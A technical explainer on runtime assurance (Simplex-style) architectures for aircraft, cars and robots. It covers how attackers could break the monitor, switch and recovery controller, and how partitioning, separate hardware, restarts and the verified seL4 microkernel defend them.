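# Protecting the monitor, switch and recovery controller of runtime assurance systems from cyberattack

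## What does runtime assurance guarantee, and how could an attacker void the guarantee?

Runtime assurance is a way to design control systems for aircraft, cars, spacecraft and other machines whose failure could kill people. A controller that nobody has proved safe operates the machine, while a simpler and much more thoroughly checked set of components monitors the machine and takes over before it breaks a safety limit. The unproven controller can be a neural network, a commercial autopilot without development records, or a person. Engineers use runtime assurance when they cannot show in advance that the controller itself will always behave well. To show this in commercial aviation, designers must deal with any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that neural networks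 are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

Runtime assurance makes safety depend on a few small components, which gives an attacker a reason to target them. Designers of vehicle electronics could once assume that failures were random and independent, but network connections made that assumption invalid, according to Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the final report of a US military research project on drones that resist hacking. An attacker can cause several failures at once and time them for the worst moment.

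The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter is a well-known example of runtime assurance. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet went into a dive and dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system has saved 13 pilots in 12 incidents. The F-35 now has it too, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to its own fighters.

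### The parts

The names of the parts come from a standard for uncrewed aircraft with the designation F3269-21, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021). ASTM, an international standards body, uses the term "complex function" for the untrusted controller. Four further components have to be "assured", which means that the designer holds enough evidence of their quality:

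- The input manager takes in data from sensors and other systems, some of it unreliable, checks that it is valid and consistent, and passes on data that the other three components can use.
- The safety monitor continuously evaluates the vehicle, the untrusted controller or both, and selects who should be in control.
- The switch passes one source of commands to the rest of the vehicle, following the monitor's selection.
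- The recovery controller (ASTM's "recovery function") produces commands meant to keep the vehicle in a safe state.

In Auto GCAS, the pilot takes the place of the untrusted controller. The monitor projects the path the jet would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a buffer. When the path cuts into the buffer, the recovery controller overrides the pilot's commands, rolls the jet to wings-level and pulls 5g until the jet is clear of the terrain.

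Auto GCAS also shows why the input manager belongs on the list. A recovery controller with bad data can be worse than none, and the designers had to make sure a failed navigation unit could not make the system roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Simple defences include checking that readings are in a reasonable range and that each component still sends its regular "heartbeat" signal. ASTM also describes a stronger check, in which software compares independent measurements against a model of how the vehicle behaves. For example, if the altimeter shows a steep climb while the accelerometers and airspeed show level flight, one of them is wrong.

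*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the working group that revised the standard, states that the monitor, switch and recovery controller must meet the assurance level that the untrusted controller's job would require. If that job would require Level A, the strictest, so would all three components. The vehicle may also operate only where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery controller can deal with it, a region the standard calls coverage. Outside that region, the designer must add a monitor or recovery controller, or forbid the operation.

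The design is older than the standard. Nagarajan and colleagues trace it to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed in 1998 and Sha described in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. Its inventors wanted to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to upgrade control software while the machines kept running. Classical Simplex has a high-performance controller, a verified safe controller and a decision module that chooses between them. The decision module does the work of ASTM's monitor and switch.

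Simplex is still the usual starting point for vehicles that run on machine learning. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) adopt it as the runtime layer and describe it as separating capability from authority. However capable the learned controller is, it controls the vehicle only while the monitor's conditions hold. Engineers accept lower performance from the recovery controller so that they can analyse it. Depending on the vehicle, it may only brake, hover or slow down.

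### The safety argument

The case for runtime assurance is a short mathematical argument. Let x be the vehicle's state, a list of numbers such as position, speed and heading. Let S be the set of safe states, for example every state in which the vehicle has not hit anything.

A vehicle can be in S and still be certain to leave it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It is still in S because it has not hit the wall, but no controller can save it. The argument therefore needs a smaller set R, the recoverable states, from which the recovery controller can keep the vehicle inside S from then on using the vehicle's actual brakes, motors or control surfaces. A monitor that waits until the vehicle reaches the edge of S acts too late. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, calls confusing R with S a common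 error in practice.

Reaction takes time too. Let δ be the longest time that can pass between a measurement that the monitor approves and the moment when the recovery controller's commands take effect, should the next check fail. It includes one full cycle of the monitor, the time to read and process the sensors, the time to compute the decision, and the time for the recovery controller to start moving the vehicle. Write Reach(x, δ) for every state that the vehicle could get to from x within that time, whatever the untrusted controller commands and whatever the wind does within assumed limits. The rule for the monitor is then:

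The untrusted controller keeps control at x only if Reach(x, δ) ⊆ R.

The states that pass this test form the trigger set T, inside which the monitor does not intervene. T lies inside R, which lies inside S.

The proof goes one cycle at a time. Suppose the vehicle is in T when the monitor checks it. By the definition of T, the vehicle will still be in R when the delay ends, whatever the untrusted controller does in the meantime. If the next check passes, the same reasoning applies from the new state. If the check fails, the recovery controller takes over from a state in R, and by the definition of R it can keep the vehicle in S. So a vehicle that starts in T never leaves S.

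The car and the wall show what the delay costs. Let the car be at distance d from the wall with speed v, and let a be the rate at which the brakes can slow it. Stopping takes a distance of v²/2a, so R contains every state with d of at least v²/2a. Now suppose that the untrusted controller could accelerate towards the wall, also at rate a, during the whole delay. The monitor must then require

d ≥ v²/2a + 2vδ + aδ².

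At 20 metres per second, with a equal to 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 40 metres to stop. A delay of 0.1 seconds raises this distance to about 44 metres, and 0.5 seconds raises it to about 61 metres.

Real vehicles have far more than two numbers in their state, and finding R is the hard part. Designers can compute a region in advance and store it, or have the monitor simulate the recovery manoeuvre in every cycle, as Auto GCAS does. Stored regions tend to be smaller than the true R, so they restrict the untrusted controller more than necessary. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the limit on how permissive a Simplex system can be. Its method builds the region while the vehicle runs, to suit the vehicle's circumstances.

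The proof covers any command from the untrusted controller, whatever the reason for it. The vehicle therefore stays in S whether the commands come from a neural network that has been fooled, a buggy autopilot or an autopilot under an attacker's complete control. The attacker can still spoil the mission by steering towards the edge of T, which forces a handover whenever the attacker chooses. Al-Eryani notes that runtime assurance turns a safety failure into a loss of availability but leaves the attacker able to influence the switch. To cause a crash, the attacker has to break one of the conditions that the proof assumes.

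### Five conditions, and the attacks that break them

| Condition | Kind of attack that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The state estimate is accurate to within a known bound | Deception: false or misleading sensor data |
| The code of the monitor, switch and recovery controller is correct and unaltered | Corruption: exploiting a flaw in that code, or overwriting it |
| Every actuator command passes through the switch | Bypass: reaching the actuators by another route |
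| The monitor runs on time in every cycle | Starvation: using up the processor or another shared resource |
| The untrusted side cannot take control back | Recapture: forcing or faking the release of the recovery controller |

A monitor works from an estimate of the state x, not the true state, and deception attacks corrupt that estimate. If the estimate's error has a known bound, the designer can keep the safety argument valid by applying the test to every state within that distance of the estimate, which amounts to a larger safety margin. But an attacker who feeds in false readings can push the error beyond that margin.

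In a study of a learned controller that balances load between mobile-phone cells, Al-Eryani worked out how much redundancy a monitor needs to withstand falsified measurements. In the idealised case of noise-free sensors and no reaction delay, a monitor that leaves the untrusted controller alone throughout T can guarantee safety against an attacker who controls q measurement channels if and only if the state can still be determined after removing any 2q channels. Three altimeters are enough for one compromised channel, because removing any two leaves one. Two are not enough, because if one reads 300 feet and the other 3,000, the monitor cannot tell which is correct, and extra computing power does not help. The monitor can always take the lower reading and pull up, but then the attacker can force a pull-up at any time. Cryptography is only a partial defence, because an authentic message can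 still contain a false reading.

Corruption undermines the assumption that the software computes what the designers worked out on paper. An attacker might exploit a programming mistake in the monitor by sending it a malformed message, or take over a less important program on the same computer and use it to write into the monitor's memory. Nagarajan and colleagues warn designers to protect the monitor in particular from corruption by unassured data. This is difficult in some designs because the monitor reads the untrusted controller's output directly. When they wrote, the working group was still discussing whether that output should go through the input manager first.

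In the proof, the recovery controller "takes over", but it can do so only if the switch is the sole route to the motors and control surfaces. A bypass can be as simple as a shared data bus on which the untrusted computer can address the motor controllers. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, deal with this by giving all sensing and actuation to the protected side of their system. Their neural controller, tested on a small rover and an inverted pendulum, can only submit commands for the protected side to accept or discard.

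Starvation makes δ longer than the designer assumed, so the handover can come too late even if the monitor's code and data are correct. Auto GCAS shows how little time there is. Its designers measured the "time available", where zero means that the recovery would just scrape the ground, and counted an activation as nuisance-free if less than 1.5 seconds remained. Delaying any of those recoveries by another 1.5 seconds would cause a crash.

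The guarantee may be void even without an attacker. Nesti and colleagues observe that the software and graphics processors that run neural networks are optimised for average rather than worst-case speed, so their delays vary widely, and programs on one chip also compete for caches, buses and memory.

A runtime assurance system can also be designed to tolerate a slow monitor. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a decision module that always keeps a sequence of commands it has already checked, such as steering to the roadside and stopping. If a new check does not finish in time, the vehicle follows the stored sequence. However, something still has to run on time to issue the stored commands.

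Recapture happens after a handover. Returning control is a normal part of the design, and in ASTM's definition the monitor commands the switch "back to the Complex Function" when appropriate. Some systems return control as soon as the state is safe again. Others are "latched" and keep the recovery controller in charge until a separate condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a human's approval. The safety argument holds either way, provided that the monitor applies the full test before releasing control. It fails if the untrusted controller can send the release signal itself or restart the monitor into a state where it is not monitoring.

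Auto GCAS deliberately breaks this condition. Its requirements allow the pilot to interrupt a recovery and to turn the system off, and that off switch was important in getting pilots to trust it. The system also stays inactive during landing, during aerial refuelling and when a supporting subsystem has failed. These exceptions are sensible when the untrusted controller is a pilot, who wants to avoid a crash. If software replaces the pilot, an attacker can disable the protection by imitating any of the exceptions, for example by making the aircraft appear to be landing.

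### The weight-on-skids simulation

Boeing has simulated what happens when a small decision of this sort goes wrong. The work was part of a project led by Rockwell Collins and funded under High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program of the US defence research agency DARPA. Boeing contributed the Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Its flight software includes a function called "weight on wheels", or "weight on skids" for a helicopter with skids, that determines whether the helicopter is in the air or on the ground.

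That yes-or-no answer sets the control gains, which determine how strongly the flight computer corrects a given error in attitude or speed. The gains have to be low on the ground, because strong corrections would make a helicopter resting on its skids unstable. In the air they have to be high enough to keep it stable while it manoeuvres. In this conventional design, if the software is in ground mode while the helicopter is airborne, the corrections are too weak to hold it steady. A helicopter on the ground with its software in flight mode can tip over sideways, an accident known as dynamic rollover.

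In Boeing's simulator, the helicopter could lose control if the function reported that it was on the ground while it was airborne. The attacker did not have to change the control laws, which worked as designed for a helicopter on the ground. Boeing ran the experiment only in simulation because flying a compromised algorithm near the ground posed an unnecessary risk, even with a safety pilot on board.

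Boeing assumed that an attacker had exploited a flaw in the weight-on-skids function and made it produce the wrong output. Boeing did not try to build such an attack, so the simulation is good evidence about the consequences but does not show how hard the attack would be. The function is not a safety monitor, but it resembles one because both reduce a lot of sensor data to a choice of which control behaviour flies the aircraft, and the rest of the system acts on that choice without checking it.

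### The computing terms behind the defences

Except for deception, the attacks in the table target a computer, and the defences against them come from operating system design.

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It runs with full privilege over the hardware and controls which program uses the processor, memory and devices. Ordinary programs can use these only through the kernel. A flaw in the kernel is much more serious than a flaw in an ordinary program, because whoever controls the kernel can change anything on the machine.

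Memory protection stops one program from reading or overwriting another's data. The kernel sets up tables that list which memory each program may use, and the processor checks every access against them. Without this protection, a hacked camera program could rewrite the monitor.

A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, made with some help from the processor, that can run a complete operating system as a "guest". A hypervisor is the software that creates virtual machines and keeps them apart. Designers use virtual machines to run large, familiar systems such as Linux, which neural networks usually need, on the same chip as the safety functions without having to trust those systems.

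Rockwell Collins demonstrated the difference isolation makes with a small quadcopter in April 2017. The attackers used an unsecured Wi-Fi link to get into a Linux virtual machine that ran the camera software. In a version of the system with a known flaw, they reached memory outside the virtual machine and replaced the cryptographic keys for the radio link. The real ground station lost contact, and the attackers ordered the quadcopter to land in "hostile territory". In the secure version, the same attempt found only blank memory. The demonstration covered only one flaw, which the team knew about beforehand, so it illustrates isolation but gives little evidence of how effective isolation is in general.

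A partition is a region of a computer whose memory and processor time other software can affect only through declared channels. Memory protection alone is not enough, because it keeps other software from corrupting the partition's memory but not from starving it of processor time. A virtual machine can serve as a partition if its hypervisor protects both. Nesti and colleagues put the monitor and the recovery controller in one virtual machine and the neural controller in another, with a hypervisor that also reserves cache space and memory bandwidth for each.

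The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a given security or safety property to hold. In the original Simplex architecture, Mehmood and colleagues place the decision module and the safe controller in it. On a real computer, it also includes the kernel, the processor and anything else able to alter those two components. If the monitor is an ordinary Linux program, the trusted computing base includes the whole Linux kernel, and one serious kernel bug is enough to void the guarantee. Partitions or separate hardware for the monitor can make the trusted computing base smaller.

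Mehmood and colleagues instead check each recovery plan while the vehicle runs, so nobody has to verify the recovery controller beforehand. Their theorem guarantees safety whatever either controller outputs, provided that the decision module is correct and starts with a safe plan. However, the decision module has more to compute, and the stored plan must be protected from tampering.

People can hope to prove everything on a short list correct. Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that software meets a written specification. Testing covers only some of the inputs a program might receive, and an attacker will look for the others. A proof covers every input, as long as the specification describes what the designers wanted and the assumptions about the hardware hold.

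The HACMS researchers applied such methods on a small scale, to the weight-on-skids function. Carnegie Mellon University and the company SpiralGen had developed a tool that turns a mathematical description of a control algorithm into code through formally verified steps. Boeing used the tool to produce a new version of the function, which in simulation gave the correct answer under an attack that induced a floating-point error, an error in the computer's arithmetic on fractional numbers.

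## Where should the monitor, switch and recovery controller run?

Operating system designers met a similar problem in the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of experts how to stop a malicious user who had legitimate access to the machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out the panel's answer, the reference monitor. A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

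- It must be tamperproof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If an attacker can alter the mechanism, its checks can't be trusted. Any program that can skip the checks becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be tamperproof and small. There are no grounds for certifying the system unless someone can establish that the mechanism works in every case.

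In a runtime assurance system, the monitor and switch together act as a reference monitor for the actuators. The untrusted controller sends commands to move the vehicle, and the switch passes or blocks them according to the vehicle's state instead of a fixed list. The three requirements for a reference monitor therefore apply. The monitor must be protected from corruption, the untrusted controller must have no way to bypass it, and its code must be small enough for people to check. If the untrusted controller has another route to the motors, it becomes part of the trusted computing base, and someone would have to verify its neural network.

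A reference monitor that stops working can leave everyone locked out, which protects the data. But an aircraft needs a steady stream of commands, so a switch that stops working can cause a crash. The monitor, switch and recovery controller must therefore also run on time, a fourth requirement.

Anderson applied the three requirements to a commercial operating system, GCOS III on a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended this restriction when it performed input, output and other work for a program. The operating system as a whole did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it several times.

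### Sharing an operating system with the untrusted controller

Designers have four main places to put the trusted parts of a runtime assurance system. The table compares how well each one protects those parts once an attacker controls the untrusted side.

| Placement | What joins the trusted computing base | Conditions it can protect | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same operating system as the untrusted controller | The whole operating system, its drivers and the processor | None, if the attacker gains control of the kernel | No extra hardware, but every system update can affect the monitor |
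| Separate processor or programmable chip | That device, its software or circuits, and its connections | Unaltered code, sole route to the actuators, timing, control of the release | Extra weight, power and wiring; a delay on the link; often hands-on updates |
| Partition on a shared processor | The separation kernel or hypervisor, its configuration, the processor, and all software in the monitor's partition | The same four, with timing the hardest | A small delay for messages; each device needs an owner; a configuration to maintain |
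| Trusted execution environment | The processor's security hardware and firmware, and the software inside the environment | Unaltered code; the other three only if the protected side also controls a timer and the actuators | A delay on each entry; dependence on the chip maker for fixes |

A good placement can stop the untrusted side from changing a sensor's reading on its way to the monitor, but only if the sensor is connected to the protected side. No placement can ensure that the reading itself is accurate.

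Early Simplex designs ran the complex controller, the safety controller and the decision module as programs on one operating system. This protects the vehicle from mistakes in the complex controller but not from mistakes in the layers below it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes how a fault in the real-time operating system can crash the safety controller or the decision module, leaving the vehicle unprotected. An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can cause the same failure deliberately.

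### Separate hardware

In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) moved the trusted parts, the safety controller and the decision module, off the main processor and onto a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the designer can configure. The decision module can then run as a circuit, with no operating system beneath it. They built a version of this design, called System-Level Simplex, for an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. The pendulum withstood faults injected into both the controller and the operating system. They also designed a heart pacemaker this way.

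The trusted hardware can also be an ordinary processor. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog describe a NASA research aircraft weighing up to 115 pounds that carries a dedicated runtime assurance processor next to a commercial autopilot. When a monitor detects danger, it requests a manoeuvre, and a "command coupler" translates the request for the autopilot. Because recovery depends on the autopilot, the autopilot stays in the trusted computing base even though the monitor has its own computer.

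A second computer adds weight, takes up space and draws power. Nesti and colleagues consider the duplicated hardware unsuitable for vehicles with tight limits on all three. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, from the Abu Dhabi research institute TII, also cites these limits as an obstacle for small drones. A larger aircraft can accommodate a second computer more easily, and Boeing's Little Bird already had separate mission and flight computers.

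### S3A

*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) adapted System-Level Simplex, a defence against faults, to defend against attacks, and named the result the Secure System Simplex Architecture. It was a response to Stuxnet, a worm that reprogrammed industrial controllers. Stuxnet drove motors that normally ran at 807 to 1,210 hertz up to 1,410 hertz and then down to 2, while the operators saw normal readings. The S3A design assumes that an attacker will get in, perhaps with full administrator rights over the main computer, and aims to keep the physical machine safe afterwards.

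Their test machine was another inverted pendulum, a rod mounted on a cart. The rod had to stay upright and the cart near the middle of its track. The complex controller ran 50 times a second on an ordinary PC under Linux, while the decision module and safety controller ran on an FPGA. In the standard version, the PC reads the sensors and drives the motor. The team rewired the pendulum so that the sensors and motor connected to the FPGA, and the PC could only write a proposed command into the FPGA's memory. This meets Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check.

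S3A also monitors the PC. Control programs are usually simple and take almost the same time in every cycle, so an intruder's extra code makes them run longer. The PC sends a brief message to the FPGA when the control task starts and when it ends. It also sends messages while idle, so that an intruder cannot let the control task run normally and run other code during the idle time. The FPGA compares the time between messages with a permitted minimum and maximum. If a message comes too early or too late, the safety controller takes over.

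To set those limits, the team ran the control code up to a million times. In a series of 100,000 runs, nearly all took between 13,070 and 14,660 processor clock cycles. The difference of 1,590 cycles, about 0.6 microseconds, is the smallest change in running time that S3A could catch. The paper's abstract describes this as the time needed to detect an intrusion, but according to the measurements, detection could take up to 5.7 microseconds, the longest the FPGA would wait for the message that ends the control task.

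Detection was still far faster than with a decision module that looked only at the pendulum's state. That module took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds, to react when the team sent the motor full voltage in the direction that would topple the rod soonest. (The paper's results table gives 10 milliseconds, which does not fit a controller that runs 50 times a second.) Each timing message took only 0.05 microseconds of the PC's time.

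The test conditions favoured S3A. The team imitated malware by adding an arithmetic loop to the control code, and did not try an attack designed to avoid detection. They also turned off interrupts during the control task and switched off a neighbouring processor core to keep the timing steady.

Mohan and colleagues state several limits themselves:

- Engineers have to design a system for S3A from the start, because the decision module must sit between the controller and the machine.
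- An attacker may be able to imitate the signals that the FPGA watches. If the PC reported how many instructions it had executed, for example, malware could record normal values and replay them.
- The timing check is weak when a program's normal running time varies widely, and engineers must set the timing limits by hand.
- The FPGA's own logic must be correct, and nobody should be able to reconfigure it while the system runs.
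- The decision module protects only against dangers that its designers listed in advance. If it did not monitor motor speed, it would let Stuxnet's commands through.

Variable running time matters most for vehicles that use machine learning. In Nesti and colleagues' pendulum experiment, the full loop through a neural controller took from 289 to 3,976 microseconds, and an intruder could hide a lot of computation in that range. However, S3A's safety argument does not depend on the timing check, because an attacker who imitated the timing perfectly would still have to get dangerous commands past the decision module.

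### Partitions on one processor

Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, proposed a way to get most of the benefit of separate computers from a single one. Earlier security kernels imposed one policy on the whole system and then had to exempt programs that could not work under it, such as the manager of a shared printer, which had to read secret files and then delete them in a way the policy forbade. Verifying the system required verifying these privileged programs along with the kernel, and there was no theory of what to prove about them.

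Rushby suggested designing the system as if each component had its own computer, with wires only between the components that needed to communicate. A "separation kernel" then reproduces this arrangement on one processor, giving each component an environment indistinguishable from its own computer. The kernel only keeps components apart and carries messages along the permitted channels, and it contains no security policy.

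His main example was a device that encrypts messages before they enter a network. One component faces the user's computer, another faces the network, and the encryption unit sits between them. The two outer components also need to exchange some unencrypted information, such as addresses, so a small "censor" checks everything sent on that second path. The component facing the user can be large and unverified because its data can reach the network only through the encryption unit or the censor. A runtime assurance system has the same layout, with the untrusted controller in the large component and the monitor and switch between it and the actuators.

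Rushby also worked out what one would have to prove about such a kernel. Let s be the state of the whole computer and op(s) its state after partition A executes an instruction. Let A(s) and B(s) be the parts of the state that partitions A and B can see. Two of his conditions are:

A(op(s)) = op_A(A(s))

B(op(s)) = B(s)

Here op_A is what the instruction would do on a computer that belonged to A alone. The first equation means that the instruction has the same effect on A as it would on that computer. The second means that nothing A does changes anything B can see. If A holds the untrusted controller and B holds the monitor, the second equation rules out the corruption attack. Four more conditions cover input and output devices.

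These equations describe complete isolation, but the monitor has to receive the controller's commands. Rushby's solution was to "cut" each permitted channel on paper. Where partition A writes to memory that partition B reads, the proof gives each partition its own copy. If the partitions are then completely isolated, the shared memory was the only channel between them.

Rushby's example kernel, built by a British military research laboratory, took up only about 5,000 words of memory on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer, including its data. Its designers kept it small partly by banning direct memory access, which lets devices write to memory without going through the processor's protection. They also let each partition keep the processor until the partition released it. Rushby treated a partition that did not release it as a reliability problem, since the whole computer served a single function. In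 a runtime assurance system, the same design would let a hijacked controller hold the processor and keep the monitor from running.

Aviation dealt with the timing problem through ARINC 653, a standard for aircraft operating systems that dates from the 1990s. It was meant to let functions of different importance share one computer without a fault in a minor function disturbing a critical one. The standard requires partitioning of both memory and processor time. The system designer divides a repeating period into fixed windows and assigns each window to a partition. When a window ends, the operating system takes the processor back, whether or not the partition has finished.

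The fixed schedule makes the monitor's delay predictable but does not remove it. If the monitor has one window in every 20 milliseconds, a dangerous command may act for up to 20 milliseconds before the monitor next runs, and the designer must include that wait in δ. A car approaching a wall at 20 metres per second covers 0.4 metres in that time. If the untrusted controller accelerates during the wait as hard as the brakes can slow the car, the car also needs about 0.4 metres more to stop.

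Military computing adopted Rushby's idea under the name MILS, for Multiple Independent Levels of Security. A MILS system runs small trusted components on top of a small separation kernel, and each component enforces one part of the security policy. Evaluators can examine the kernel and each component separately. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* points out that enforcing boundaries between components in this way also simplifies proofs, since a proof about one component can ignore the inner workings of the others. The seL4 microkernel, which has about 10,000 lines of C code and a machine-checked proof of correctness, can enforce such boundaries.

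A runtime assurance system needs control over both when each partition runs and which partitions can communicate. ARINC 653, which is meant to contain faults, mainly provides control over timing, while MILS, which is meant to protect secrets, mainly provides control over communication.

Nesti and colleagues measured delays in a partitioned system on a modern chip. In their pendulum system, the neural controller ran under Linux and the protected virtual machine used a small real-time operating system. Reading the neural controller's latest command from the channel between them took at most 3.2 microseconds, and computing how close the pendulum was to instability took at most 0.4 microseconds. These delays were negligible because the monitor ran every 2 milliseconds. The monitor also checked that a fresh command had arrived, and could hand control to the safe controller if the command was late.

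The monitor tested the pendulum's current state instead of its predicted state one step ahead, partly because time and computing resources were limited. The team acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires the prediction, although omitting it caused no failure in their experiments.

Partitioning does not make the software inside a partition trustworthy. On their rover, Nesti and colleagues ran Ubuntu Linux in both virtual machines for its camera and laser-scanner drivers and robotics software. They removed Internet access and unnecessary services from the protected copy, but the trusted computing base still contained a Linux kernel. An attacker would have to reach that kernel through the channel between the partitions or through the scanner's data, which is much harder than attacking it over a network. The kernel is still far too large to meet Anderson's third requirement.

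### Trusted execution environments

Many processors have a built-in protected area called a trusted execution environment. Arm's TrustZone, for example, divides a processor into a "secure world" and a "normal world", and the hardware prevents the normal world's operating system from accessing the secure world's memory. Intel's SGX protects smaller regions, called enclaves, inside ordinary programs.

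The secure coprocessor was an earlier version of the idea. Mohan and colleagues cite IBM's 4758, which had its own processor and memory in a casing that reacted to tampering. Researchers used it to check the main computer for signs of intrusion, such as an ordinary user's identity number changing to the administrator's.

An SGX enclave is a poor place for a safety monitor. The untrusted operating system decides when the enclave runs and controls the devices, so an attacker who cannot alter the monitor can still stop or bypass it. TrustZone fits better because designers can give the secure world its own timer that interrupts the normal world and sole access to the device that drives the motors. Without these protections, the monitor's code is safe from tampering, but an attacker can still keep the monitor from running or bypass it.

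This placement needs no extra board, and the secure world can run its own small operating system. But the vehicle's designers depend on hardware and firmware that they usually cannot inspect and that only the chip maker can repair.

### Restarting the computer to remove an intruder

Later researchers looked for designs that needed less special hardware than S3A. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) notes that an isolated unit for the safety controller and decision logic is hard to provide on most commercial multicore chips. The trusted and untrusted software can instead share a computer but run at different times. A restart wipes the computer's working memory and reloads clean software from storage that an attacker cannot change, removing the intruder for at least a short time.

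Either a crash or a timer can trigger the restart. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) models both kinds. A system that restarts only after a crash stays corrupted until one happens, so it does little against an intruder who avoids causing one. A timer restarts the computer whether or not anyone has noticed a problem.

Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, used a timer, and they relied on the fact that physical machines take time to move from a safe state to an unsafe one. After each restart, the computer keeps its network and other external connections off. During this "secure execution interval" the recovery controller flies the vehicle, while another program works out how long the vehicle could survive with an attacker in full control. It looks for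 a restart time that satisfies two tests:

- No command the attacker could send would break a safety limit before the next reboot is complete.
- Wherever the attacker has left the vehicle by then, the recovery controller can bring it back to a recoverable state without breaking a limit on the way.

This is the ordinary runtime assurance argument with a much longer δ, which now covers the time until the next restart plus the reboot itself. If no restart time passes the tests, the recovery controller stays in charge and moves the vehicle further from danger. Once the program finds a restart time that passes, it sends that time to a timer on a separate microcontroller. The computer opens its connections and starts the main controller only after this step. The timer accepts only one setting per restart, so an attacker who arrives later cannot postpone the reboot.

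The available time depends heavily on the machine. The longest safe interval was 1.23 seconds for a laboratory helicopter with two fans and 6,235 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters, for a simulated warehouse heating system. Rebooting the helicopter's computer took 0.39 seconds. Abdi and colleagues calculated that the main controller would be available 64.3% of the time on the helicopter and 99.9% of the time in the warehouse.

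They then tested the helicopter against three simulated intruders. One killed the main control program, one replaced sensor readings inside the computer with false ones, and one switched off the fans as soon as the secure interval ended. The helicopter never hit the surface below it. Under the attack on the fans, though, it spent nearly all its time rebooting or recovering and made no progress along its path.

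The trusted computing base here is the timer, the read-only storage, and all the software that runs during the secure interval. The guarantee also assumes that an attacker can get in only through the connections that the computer has turned off, so jamming the sensors from outside would void it. The approach suits slow systems such as heating, but Abdi and colleagues warn that very unstable machines might need to restart so often that they could do nothing else.

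### Why a second copy of the monitor does not stop an attacker

Engineers often guard against hardware failure by running two or three copies of a critical component. Suppose each copy of a monitor has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in any hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that two copies fail in the same hour is one in ten billion.

A software flaw is different because every copy of the monitor contains it. If a malformed message lets an attacker take over one monitor, the same message will work on the second as soon as it arrives there. The chance that both fail is then about the same as the chance that one does. Voting among three identical monitors does not help either, since the attacker will control the majority.

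Restarting also removes the intruder but not the flaw that let it in, so the intruder may use the flaw again after every reboot, as Abdi and colleagues point out. Their system partly addresses this by creating and scheduling its tasks in a different order after each restart, so that an attack tuned to the old order may fail. The hypervisor in Nesti and colleagues' system can shut down a virtual machine that behaves abnormally and restore a trusted backup, but the backup will have the same flaw as the original.

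Independently written monitors are harder to defeat together, but they can share a mistake in their specification, and a false sensor reading can make them all wrong. Extra testing also has limits because, as Anderson observed, hired attackers who find no way into a system may have missed something, so its security remains unknown. Identical copies on separate computers are still worth having on an aircraft because they protect against a burnt-out chip or a loose connector.

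## What has been proved about the seL4 microkernel?

Partitions protect a monitor only as well as the kernel enforces them. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code, and Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, counts about ten critical Linux exploits a year on the main public list of vulnerabilities. Designers of safety-critical systems therefore tend to choose a microkernel, an operating-system kernel reduced to the few mechanisms that must run with full hardware privilege. File systems, network software and most device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. A smaller kernel gives an attacker less code to attack, but commercial microkernel systems such as QNX and INTEGRITY have had critical vulnerabilities too.

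The seL4 microkernel is small enough for people to prove its code correct. It has between about 10,000 and 16,000 lines of code, depending on the processor, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A team at the Australian research organisation NICTA and the University of New South Wales (UNSW) completed the central proof on 29 July 2009. The Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the team eliminated the last "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, that day.

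### How capabilities control access

seL4 provides only a few things:

- A thread is a running program, or one strand of a program that does several things at once. The kernel decides which thread uses the processor.
- An address space is the set of memory that a thread can use.
- An endpoint is a meeting point where one thread passes a message to another. The kernel does not store messages, so the sender waits until a receiver is ready.
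- A notification is a flag that one thread raises and another can wait for.
- An interrupt is a signal from a device that needs attention. The kernel passes it on to the device's driver, which is an ordinary program. The only driver inside the kernel is the one for its timer.

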